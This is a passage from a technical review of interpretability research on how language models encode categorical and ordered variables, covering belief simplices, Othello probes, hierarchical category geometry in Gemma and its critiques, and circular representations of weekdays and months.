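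Huang and Hahn then applied it to GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, in five tests based on earlier studies of how the model does two tasks. The first is to continue "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a book to" with "Ann", and the second is to complete a span of years with a later year. Each test concerns one piece of information, such as the name of the subject. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from a text where that information differed, and measured the effect on the output.

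They summarised the effects with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces matter equally and close to 1 if a single subspace does all the work. They calculated it for the raw effects, for the effects divided by each subspace's number of dimensions, and for the effects divided by its variance. Averaged over the five tests, the scores were:

| Method | Raw | Per dimension | Per variance | Overall |
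|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse autoencoder directions | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Principal components (better of two orders) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The second-best method groups the directions found by a sparse autoencoder into subspaces. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. This method did about as well as the new one on raw effects, so the new method's lead of 0.71 to 0.56 comes almost entirely from the two adjusted scores. Huang and Hahn report results from the settings that scored best on these tests, so 0.71 is probably somewhat optimistic.

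Many of the subspaces were interpretable. For one occurrence of the token "a", four subspaces of the same layer encoded the token itself, the token before it, its position in the text and the topic. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model from Alibaba, was given prompts containing a false statement, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature". One 256-dimensional subspace affected only answers from the model's own knowledge, and a 64-dimensional one affected only answers copied from the prompt.

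The search is still too coarse for most categorical variables. Its smallest blocks had 32 dimensions, so a language tetrahedron, which needs only three, would share its block with other information.

### Features that occur together

Many real features are neither exclusive nor independent. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together. If their directions are similar, an active "December" raises the output for "Christmas", and the overlap helps the reconstruction because "Christmas" is usually present too.

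The output for feature i, before the bias and ReLU, is

‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ,

where fᵢ is the feature's value. Suppose the features are so strongly correlated that they vary in no more independent ways than the network has dimensions. After centring, the best linear network reconstructs them all exactly, so the second term must equal (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ. The other features supply exactly the part of the signal that feature i's own direction leaves out.

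This arrangement also needs smaller weights. With m dimensions and d features, the squared weights sum to m, compared with about d if each feature has a direction of length one and ReLU removes the interference. A narrow network or a training penalty on large weights therefore favours this arrangement.

Prieto and colleagues tested this on 12 artificial features with circular correlations. The network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and at right angles to one another when it had 12. In the Wikipedia network, words clustered by meaning with 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers penalised large weights. The months formed a circle because January appears more often with December and February than with August.

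These results seem to conflict with those of Huang and Hahn, whose networks let exclusive features overlap and separated features that occur together. But their two groups of features were independent, so a feature in one group carried no information about the other. In the Wikipedia data, several months can appear in one passage, and each makes the neighbouring months more likely. The month in which an event happened is a different variable, because it takes only one value. A circle of month words could therefore reflect which words appear together, even if the network has no variable for the month of the event.

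Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether an arrangement reflects which categories tend to appear together in the data. Networks trained to add numbers on a clock also develop circles, although every pair of numbers appears together equally often in their data. These networks need the circle's coordinates to do the addition.

Both effects might occur at once for languages. French words appear together, so their directions should cluster, while the features "in French" and "in German" exclude each other and should point apart. No experiment described here has tested this combination.

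### Uncertainty as a point in a simplex

In Huang and Hahn's toy model, the network never has to represent uncertainty about which feature is active. In language modeling, the text so far often doesn't determine a variable's value, and a model predicts best if it keeps a probability for each possible value. To study this, researchers use hidden Markov models, random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. A network trained on the tokens has to infer the hidden state. The belief state is the set of probabilities of the hidden states, given the tokens so far. With three hidden states, these probabilities are the barycentric coordinates of a point in a triangle.

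Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied a process called Mess3, which has states 1, 2 and 3 and tokens A, B and C. In one version, the process stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.6 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.2. If all states are equally likely at first, the belief after an A is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If the next token is B, the update is:

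| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After a possible move | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Times the chance of emitting B | 0.096 | 0.156 | 0.052 |
| Divided by the total, 0.304 | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

The first entry in the second row, for example, is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.48. State 2 is now the most likely, but because of the earlier A, state 1 is still nearly twice as likely as state 3.

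No input takes the belief to a corner of the triangle. Even an endless run of As raises the probability of state 1 to only about 0.82. The class means are even closer to the centre. After one token, the average belief over inputs whose true state is 1 is (0.44, 0.28, 0.28), so the three class means form a triangle with sides only 16% as long as the full triangle's. In a network that stores beliefs, adding the difference between two class means would change the belief much less than switching from certainty about one state to certainty about another.

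In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on a version of Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its final activations to the true belief states. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal pattern that the beliefs form inside the triangle. The map also worked on inputs left out of the fit. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs before fitting, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

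This is good evidence for a flat simplex, because the uncertain inputs had the right coordinates between the corners. It doesn't show that the triangle is equilateral in the network, since a linear map can stretch and shear a triangle.

In Mess3, the probabilities of the next token determine the belief state, so the transformer might have stored only its next prediction. Shai and colleagues therefore tried a process that emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, in which different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. Distances between the fitted points matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between predictions (R² = 0.31). But the researchers recovered the beliefs only after joining the activations from all layers, so a probe on any one layer would have missed part of the structure.

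Piotrowski and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer computes the beliefs. An exact update needs the previous belief, but attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, handles all earlier tokens in parallel. It adds a separate correction for each token, which in this version of Mess3 is multiplied by 0.55 for each step back. For A followed by B, their formula gives about (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), while the exact update gives (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The rest of the layer then adjusts these estimates so that they form nearly the correct shape.

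In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, and the error of a linear probe for the beliefs fell fairly smoothly. In a run of 100 million steps, the error later rose and began to level off. A transformer of finite size cannot compute these beliefs exactly, so it may settle on an arrangement that is only close to the true simplex.

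### Several hidden variables at once

A text has a language, a topic and an author at the same time. Five such variables with three values each have 243 combinations, so a single simplex with one vertex per combination needs 242 dimensions. If the variables are independent given the tokens, five separate triangles hold the same information in 10 dimensions.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five such processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. They merged the five outputs at each step into a single token, so nothing in the data marked the separate processes. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, and the subspaces of the five processes were nearly orthogonal. Networks with 480 dimensions, enough for the combined version, gave similar results.

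The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes beliefs about the five processes depend on each other. Representing these beliefs in separate triangles then loses information. The transformers still started with about 10 dimensions. They expanded into more only when there was a lot of noise, and only later in training. A preference for separate subspaces may therefore lead a network to separate variables that are not fully independent.

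Huang and Hahn's toy model also represented different variables in orthogonal subspaces, but it fit 20 values into five dimensions. That works if at most one value is active. To recover every possible probability distribution over 20 values with a linear map, a network needs all 19 dimensions of the simplex. A large model with limited space might therefore store the most likely language compactly and its uncertainty only roughly.

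Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, tested whether a transformer uses such beliefs. They trained it on the outputs of two simulated agents that respond to each other, and a linear probe recovered the belief about each agent almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). They then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence. This moved the predictions about 98% of the way to those implied by the new belief. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions, as expected from a flat simplex. The method did not work well for every process they tried.

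### The Othello board

Othello is a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip trapped discs of the other colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer trained only on lists of moves. The researchers used probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). Linear probes did poorly. The network seemed to store each square's three-valued state in a form that linear probes could not read.

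A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes had failed because of the choice of categories. They worked when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. Adding vectors along the probes' directions also changed the network's moves in the expected way. These labels suit the task because the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, whatever their colour.

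Linear probes failed on the original labels because of the exclusive-or problem from the previous section. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. If discs of each colour are "mine" as often as "yours", a linear probe can't use whether a disc is "mine" to predict its colour.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a recent repetition:

| Labels | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
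|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.745 | 0.892 |
| Mine, yours, empty | 0.986 | 0.985 |

A rule that records who placed each disc and ignores all the flips scores higher than the linear probe's 0.745. The same rule even achieves much of the nonlinear probe's accuracy on colour, so the relative labels give much stronger evidence that the network tracks the board.

A gap between linear and nonlinear probes can mean that the researchers chose the wrong categories. For example, a linear probe for a user's profession might fail because the model instead represents how much the user knows about the current topic.

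### From toys to language models

The toy networks show what training can produce, but Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how far their results extend to real networks. Their network has to reconstruct every feature, whereas a language model has to represent only the features that help it predict text.

The processes in the 2024 study of belief states were also small, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues noted that for natural language the full belief simplex would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could store it only in compressed form. Researchers have since searched for smaller belief simplices in Google's Gemma models. The toy models with several variables also had clean boundaries between the variables, but real languages, topics and users are correlated, and a user can switch language mid-sentence.

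The most serious gap is that researchers don't know the correct answer for a language model. In Mess3, they can calculate the correct belief for every input and compare it with the activation. For a language model's persona or its representation of the user, they have to guess both the list of possible values and the right label for each text. The Othello researchers had an exact record of every board and still missed a linear representation at first because of the labels they chose.

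## Word categories measured in the output layer

Word categories involve less guesswork than personas or users, because dictionaries already record which words name animals and which of those animals are mammals. A language model's output layer has a fixed vector for every token, so researchers can measure the geometry of these categories without running any text through the model. Park and colleagues did this in their 2025 paper on categorical and hierarchical concepts, using Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 dimensions.

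### Choosing how to measure angles

Let λ(x) be the context vector for a text x, and γ(y) the unembedding vector of a token y. Since the next-token probabilities leave the angles between such vectors undetermined, one can pick any invertible matrix A and any vector γ₀ and switch to

g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀) and ℓ(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x).

Subtracting γ₀ changes every token's score by the same amount, so it has no effect on the probabilities either.

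Park and colleagues use this freedom to look for an A that puts independent concepts, such as a word's language and the sex of the person it refers to, at right angles. They call the resulting dot product the causal inner product. It also brings contexts and tokens into one space. In a talk on the paper, they give the example that "queen" minus "king" among the token vectors should then coincide with "She is the" minus "He is the" among the context vectors.

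They estimate A by whitening the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where the mean and covariance give every token in the vocabulary equal weight. After whitening, the correlation between two linear readouts across the vocabulary equals the cosine of the angle between their directions. If language and sex are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, their directions therefore meet at right angles. But whitening also makes the token vectors vary equally in every direction, whatever the model has learned, and much of the later dispute is about this side effect.

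### From a direction to a vector

A direction has no length, so one can't average or subtract directions. Park and colleagues get a length by imposing a further requirement on the direction. Adding the "animal" direction to a context should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between "dog" and "cat".

Adding a vector v to the context changes the log-odds of token y₁ against token y₀ by v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)), whatever the text. If y₁ and y₀ are both animal words, such as "cat" and "dog", this change must be zero, so all animal words must have the same projection on v. By the same argument, all other words, such as "chair", must share a single, lower projection, which is zero for a suitable choice of the origin γ₀.

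The gap b between the two projections supplies the length. If u is the "animal" direction with length one, the vector for the category is ℓ = bu, and

ℓ·g(y) / ‖ℓ‖² = 1 for animal words and 0 for all others.

Park and colleagues expect a trained model to satisfy this only approximately, with projections that scatter around 1 and 0 and a spread that is small compared with the gap between the two values.

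### Polytopes, simplices and hierarchies

They define the representation of a categorical concept as the convex hull of the vectors for its values, which is a polytope. The definition covers any list of values, even an unnatural one such as their example {dog, sandwich, running}. For natural concepts, they also require that the model can produce any probability distribution over the K values, given a suitable context vector. They prove that the K vectors then form a simplex.

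If the vectors for three values lay on one line, moving along it could not make the third value more likely without also changing the odds between the first two. If the vectors form a triangle, moving at right angles to the side joining the first two can make the third more likely while keeping those odds fixed. In general, K values have K − 1 independent log-odds, and varying them freely takes K − 1 dimensions. The proof does not show that the simplex has equal edges, so this is a weaker result than the regular simplex in image classifiers.

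Their main theorem concerns categories inside other categories. If the vectors exist, the following pairs are at right angles:

- ℓ(animal) and ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)
- ℓ(animal) and ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal)
- ℓ(animal) − ℓ(plant) and ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal)
- ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) and ℓ(dog) − ℓ(mammal)

Making an animal word more likely should not affect which kind of animal the word names, so a step towards "animal" must be at right angles to any step between kinds of animal.

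The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular refinement, and the vector for "bird" has the same "animal" part with a different refinement. The vectors for the kinds of animal form a simplex that is perpendicular to the "animal" vector and lies at that vector's length from the origin. The orthogonal and simplex descriptions of a variable differ by one shared component, which here represents the parent category. French and Spanish might likewise share a component for Romance languages.

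### The test on WordNet

WordNet is a database that arranges English words from general to specific meanings. Park and colleagues treated each entry as a category containing all the words below it. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept the categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun and 364 verb categories.

Each vector was estimated with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which gives a direction along which the category's words have nearly the same projection and lie far from the average token. This direction is proportional to the inverse covariance of the words' vectors times their mean. Using the mean alone gave more scattered projections.

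If a category has fewer words than the vectors have dimensions (here 2,048), some direction will usually give all of those words the same projection, whatever they mean. A good fit to the words used for estimation is therefore almost no evidence that a vector captures the category's meaning. To address this, Park and colleagues estimated each vector from 70% of a category's words and tested it on the other 30%. For most noun categories, the held-out words had projections near 1 and random words had projections near 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the projections of held-out words fell to about 0. The results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in Meta's LLaMA-3-8B.

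They also calculated what happens to the log-odds when one adds the difference between two category vectors, scaled to length one, to a context:

| Vector added | Change in its own contrast | Narrower contrast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | Mammal to reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | Crystal to food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | Athlete to player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

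These figures are weaker evidence than the held-out projections because Park and colleagues estimated the vectors from all the words, including those in the comparison. The average change from mammal to reptile is close to zero, but the standard deviation is 1.2, so the odds between a mammal word and a reptile word typically change by a factor of about three.

### Right angles from nested lists

To test the theorem, Park and colleagues measured the angle between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. The cosines were close to zero, as predicted, but far from zero when a random category replaced the parent. For two unrelated vectors that are perpendicular and equally long, this cosine is −0.71. So the near-zero cosines don't simply reflect unrelated vectors being orthogonal in high dimensions. But the shuffled vectors also gave cosines close to zero.

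Their explanation is that the words of the child category are also among the words of the parent. Suppose that the parent has N words, n of them in the child, and that all the word vectors are random, mutually perpendicular and of squared length d. If each category's vector is the average of its words, then

child·parent = n·d/(nN) = d/N and parent·parent = N·d/N² = d/N.

The two products are equal, so the difference between child and parent is perpendicular to the parent. This result requires only that one list of words contain the other.

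They then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so that the child's sample was no longer part of the parent's. The cosines for the real vectors stayed near zero, while those for the shuffled vectors moved to around −0.2. The random-vector calculation predicts −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child, so nested lists explain the shuffled result well.

This control is weaker evidence about hierarchy than it seems. If the child categories divide up the parent's words, the parent's average is the weighted average of the children's averages. The products (child − parent)·parent then have a weighted average of exactly zero across the children, for any set of words. Independent samples mainly test whether a category's vector stays the same when estimated from different words. The scatter of the individual products around zero would be better evidence for the theorem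 than their average.

### The objection from nonsense categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, presented at the same 2025 conference, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued that the right angles and polytopes would appear in almost any data. They ran Park and colleagues' code on made-up categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, including one that contained "banjo", "skyscraper" and "avocado". These categories formed simplices like those of the animals and showed the same right angles. Real categories did the same when the unembedding matrix was random and untrained.

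They explain this with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Suppose that whitening has made the six token vectors perpendicular and of length one. Now invent a category "blegg" containing a, b and c, and a category "rube" containing d, e and f. Divide the bleggs into three kinds with one token each: "lant" for a, "nant" for b and "blip" for c. With averages as category vectors,

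blegg = (a + b + c)/3, rube = (d + e + f)/3, lant = a, nant = b.

Three of the theorem's right angles follow:

- blegg·(lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- blegg·(lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- (blegg − rube)·(lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The three kinds of blegg also form an equilateral triangle, although the categories are meaningless. Golechha and colleagues represent "blegg" by the sum a + b + c rather than the average. With the sum, the first product is 1 − 3 = −2, so the vectors in that product are no longer perpendicular. But Park and colleagues' rule for vector length gives the average, so the example works under that rule.

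Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all of its token vectors perpendicular. It can come close for most pairs, because two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Simplices are even easier to get, because any set of up to 2,049 points in that space forms one unless the points lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the simplex would have, which random points practically never do.

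Golechha and colleagues also found that words for joy had projections around zero on the "sadness" vector, as Park and colleagues' theory predicts. Golechha and colleagues had expected negative values, because joy is the opposite of sadness. In the theory, however, "sadness" is a yes-or-no feature, and "delight" lacks it just as completely as "table" does. The result shows that a right angle in this geometry can't distinguish opposites from unrelated categories.

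Angles can be more informative when researchers measure them differently. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used unwhitened activations from inner layers of two Llama models. They built 32 axes from pairs of opposites, such as soft and hard, and compared them with a survey in which 1,750 people rated 360 words. If two scales were correlated in the survey, the matching axes tended to have similar directions. In the smaller model, three components explained over 45% of the variation among the axes, compared with the 9% they would explain if all 32 axes were perpendicular. Moving a word along one axis also changed the model's ratings of that word on other axes, roughly in proportion to the cosine between each of those axes and the first.

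These axes are contrasts rather than categories and come from another part of the network, so the study can't establish what the emotion vectors in Gemma's output layer should look like. But it is a reason not to assume that the vectors for related concepts are at right angles by default.

### Which results survive

The abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* calls the orthogonality and polytope results "trivially true" in high-dimensional spaces. This is right about some of Park and colleagues' findings but not about all of them:

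| Finding in Gemma-2B | Same result with nonsense categories or shuffled vectors? |
|---|---|
| Held-out words of a category project near 1 | No, they project near 0 |
| Sibling categories have similar vectors | No, the vectors are nearly perpendicular |
| Child minus parent is perpendicular to parent, using all words | Yes |
| The same, using independent samples of words | No, the cosine is around −0.2 |
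| The category vectors form a simplex | Yes |

The six-token example shows why held-out words matter. Estimating "blegg" from a and b alone gives the vector (a + b)/2, and the held-out token c has zero projection onto it, the same as a rube. But in Gemma, a mammal word left out of the estimate has nearly the same projection as the words used in it. High dimension and whitening can't produce this by themselves, so the output layer represents most of these categories linearly.

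The split into training and test words may still have been too easy. A category contains "dog", "dogs" and "Dog" as separate tokens, and a random split can put one in the training set and another in the test set. Shuffling the vectors also breaks up these groups of related words, so the control can't show how much of the success comes from words that share a stem. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that overlap made a large difference in an earlier experiment. A probe for whether one word names a more general category than another was over 90% accurate when only the general word was absent from its training data, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were absent.

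The evidence for the simplex is weaker, because the published figure of the kinds of animal uses vectors estimated from all the words it displays, and nonsense categories produce a similar figure. Park and colleagues stated in the abstract of an earlier workshop version that simple categorical concepts form simplices, but in the abstract of the 2025 paper they claim only that categorical concepts form polytopes.

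A cosine also can't show which of two categories is more general, because it is the same in both orders, as *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) points out. In Park and colleagues' geometry, the vectors' lengths would show this, because the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular step, so it must be longer. But the average of n random vectors of squared length d has a length of about √(d/n), so smaller categories get longer vectors whatever words they contain.

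Some evidence suggests that whitening is useful as well as risky. Without it, Park and colleagues no longer found right angles between parents and refinements, but that would also be expected if the objection is right. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) provides more independent evidence, reporting that a sparse autoencoder trained on unembedding vectors found coherent features only when the vectors were whitened.

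### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Park and colleagues derive the hierarchical geometry from the requirement that one concept can be changed without disturbing others. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from the simpler fact that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They start from word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words around it. In their model, the similarity of two words depends only on the number of steps between them in the hierarchy. For a small tree of organisms, they fitted this similarity with the curve 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × steps).

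Four of the words in that tree are "flower" and "tree", under "plant", and "bird" and "fish", under "animal". A word's similarity is 1.967 to itself, 0.166 to its sibling, and 0.014 to a word in the other branch. Among these four words, the variation along the plant-animal contrast is therefore 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.105, and the variation along the flower-tree contrast is 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801. Principal components are ordered from most to least variation, so the broad division appears before the finer ones. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds in any regular binary tree if similarity is positive and falls with distance.

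The same numbers give a nearly regular tetrahedron, with edges of length 1.90 between siblings and 1.98 across the two branches. A simplex of categories can therefore arise from co-occurrence alone.

They tested the predicted components on thousands of 15-word WordNet trees. Both word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors matched the predictions much better than shuffled labels did, and in Gemma this held with or without whitening. They also repeated Park and colleagues' angle test on artificial vectors built only from the fitted curve, and again found nearly right angles between parents and refinements.

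The hierarchical geometry is real, but it is poor evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchy, because it could reflect which words appear together. The same is true of the circle of month words. Nava and Wyart's proofs apply to word2vec, and their only evidence for Gemma is that their predictions match the measurements.

### Hierarchy in the inner layers

The output layer has one vector per token, so it has no single vector for a name that spans several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues looked for hierarchies in the inner layers of four Llama and Qwen models in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026). Their data covered locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and included only facts the models had already learned.

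For each subject area and level, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation for a child, such as "Osaka", to the activation for its parent, such as "Japan". Running the map backwards from a parent gives a direction that its children should share. This step needs only the parent's activation, so it works for parents absent from the fitting data. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

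In Llama 3.1 8B, this method chose the right parent between 52% of the time (research topics) and 93% (organisations). Averaging the children's activations reached only 29 to 47%. Subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's switched the model's answer in 35 to 67% of cases. For example, the answer for the Indian town of Silvassa changed from India to Japan. This is a harder test than Park and colleagues' test on held-out words, because whole branches of the tree were new.

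The maps worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions. A map from one subject area often still found the right parent in another, but interventions with it mostly failed there. This suggests that the model uses different features for its answers in different areas.

Sakata and colleagues also report that the clouds of parent directions have similar shapes in all five areas. On a measure of shape, the average distance between these clouds is 1.88, compared with 4.87 between the clouds and ordinary nouns. Some of that gap may come from the processing, because the parent directions had been through the fitted maps and rescaled to length one, while the nouns were raw activations.

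*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) has a cleaner control because it compares clusters of layer 8 activations from the same models before and after they were taught a taxonomy. In both small models, Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the clusters reproduced the entire tree only after the teaching, so the structure must come from what the models learned rather than from the clustering method. Neither study measures whether sibling categories form a simplex.

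### A simplex test that could fail

Random vectors also form a simplex, so finding that K category vectors form one is not evidence of meaningful structure. Equal edge lengths are not evidence either, because averages of random words are nearly perpendicular, and nonsense categories of equal size therefore form an almost perfectly regular simplex. Departures from regularity are more informative if they match the categories' meanings, for instance if the vector for mammals is closer to the one for birds than to the one for insects.

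A useful test would estimate the corners from one set of words and check whether a second set gathers at the right corners, in all K − 1 dimensions. "Dog", "dogs" and "dog" should all be in the same set. The test also needs comparisons with nonsense categories that have the same sizes and nesting, and with an untrained network. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) uses another good baseline, comparing real embeddings with random vectors that have the same covariance and go through the same whitening, so anything the whitening creates appears in both. Repeating the test without whitening would show how much the results depend on the choice of angles.

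According to the simplex theorem, some change to the context also makes one value more likely while leaving the odds among the others unchanged. A test of this should use words that were not used to find the change, and report the spread across pairs of words as well as the average. It should also measure probabilities because, as Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, two tokens' probabilities can change a great deal while the difference between their scores stays fixed. Every other token's score affects those probabilities.

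Halfway along a straight line between two context vectors, each token's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities at the two ends. The midpoint between two corners can therefore give different probabilities from an even mixture of the two. Suppose one context gives "Paris" 80%, "Berlin" 1% and "the" 19%, and the other swaps the two cities' probabilities. An even mixture would give each city about 40% and "the" 19%. The midpoint gives each city 24% and "the" 52%, because a low probability in either context lowers the geometric mean more than the ordinary average.

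The context vector has to follow a curved path to produce the even mixture. Park and colleagues also use this idea in a steering method called dual steering. At the output layer, the vector for a text that could continue in either French or English might therefore lie off the straight edge between the two languages, even if the four language means form a tetrahedron with flat faces. That deviation alone would not show that the model arranges languages on a curved surface.

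## Days, months and other ordered categories

Weekdays are mutually exclusive, like languages, but they also have an order: Monday is next to Tuesday and far from Thursday. A regular simplex can't represent these differences in distance because all its corners are equally far apart. Language models tend to arrange both days and months in calendar order on something close to a circle.

### From neighbours to a circle

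In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace these circles to how often words appear near each other. They study word vectors like word2vec's, where the dot product of two vectors approximates the logarithm of how much more often the two words appear together than chance would predict. For two months in Wikipedia, this value depends almost entirely on how many months apart they are.

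Four seasons are enough to show why this produces a circle. Suppose each season has similarity 1 to itself, a to its two neighbours and b to the opposite season:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | a | b | a |
| Summer | a | 1 | a | b |
| Autumn | b | a | 1 | a |
| Winter | a | b | a | 1 |

A principal component assigns one number to each season, such that multiplying the table by these four numbers returns the same numbers times a constant. The larger the constant, the more the vectors vary along that component. The numbers (1, 0, −1, 0) form a component with the constant 1 − b, because the row for spring gives 1 − b, the row for autumn gives b − 1 = −(1 − b), and the other two rows give a − a = 0. The same calculation shows that (0, 1, 0, −1) is also a component with the constant 1 − b.

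These are the values of a cosine and a sine at quarter turns. Plotting one against the other puts the seasons at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle. After centring, the only other component is (1, −1, 1, −1), with the constant 1 − 2a + b. This constant is smaller than 1 − b when a is larger than b, so the circle dominates if neighbouring seasons are more similar than opposite ones.

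With a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, the circle has a radius of 0.61, and the third component puts spring and autumn 0.25 above its plane and summer and winter 0.25 below. The four seasons are therefore the corners of a flattened tetrahedron. If a = b, all three constants are equal and the tetrahedron is regular, as one would expect for four equally similar languages. The circle and the simplex are compatible here because a simplex can look like a circle when one plots only its two largest components.

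Karkada and colleagues prove that if items are evenly spaced on a loop and their similarity depends only on distance, their principal components are sines and cosines. When similarity falls exponentially with distance, the slowest waves account for the most variation. For seven weekdays whose similarity halves with each step, the six components form three pairs. The pair that completes one cycle per week accounts for 60.6% of the variation, and the pairs that complete two and three cycles account for 22.7% and 16.7%.

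The faster waves also appear in language models. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted three components of Mistral 7B's representations of weekdays and months. The weekdays and months each form a loop that bends up and down along the third component, which earlier two-dimensional plots had left out.

The predicted shapes also match the month and year activations in Gemma 2 2B, although the proofs cover only word vectors. Karkada and colleagues also erased the co-occurrence statistics for every pair of months, as if months appeared together only by chance. The months still formed a circle in word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, so the months' positions can come from how often they appear with these other words. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough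 to recover the order, but number words were not.

Such shapes can come from sources other than word statistics. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to name the compass direction from one American city to another, using data in which every pair of cities appeared together equally often. A linear probe recovered the map coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on (R² = 0.98). Removing the directions that encoded the coordinates cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 22%, while keeping only those directions left it at 93%. In this case, the network learned the map because it needed the coordinates to calculate the compass direction.

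### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features, meaning multidimensional features that don't break down into simpler parts. Their definition excludes the mixtures described earlier, such as "breed of dog". It also excludes any feature that splits into two statistically independent parts after some rotation and shift of its coordinates, as location might split into latitude and longitude.

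Taken literally, this definition also excludes seven exact points on a circle, because a line through Monday and Tuesday contains two sevenths of the inputs. In practice, Engels and colleagues measure how reducible a feature is. To test for independence, they rotate the plane to find the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates. To test for mixtures, they find the thin band across the plane that contains the most points. For the weekdays in GPT-2, this band contained 47.5% of the points, less than for most other candidates.

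To find candidates, the researchers grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by cosine similarity, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the combined score. Each of the three formed a circle with its days, months or years in order, usually in the second and third components. The first component corresponded to the feature's overall strength, so the full shape was closer to a cone. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. Few of the other high-scoring groups had a clear meaning, and the researchers don't know whether features like these are rare or their method missed others.

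### Calculating with days and months

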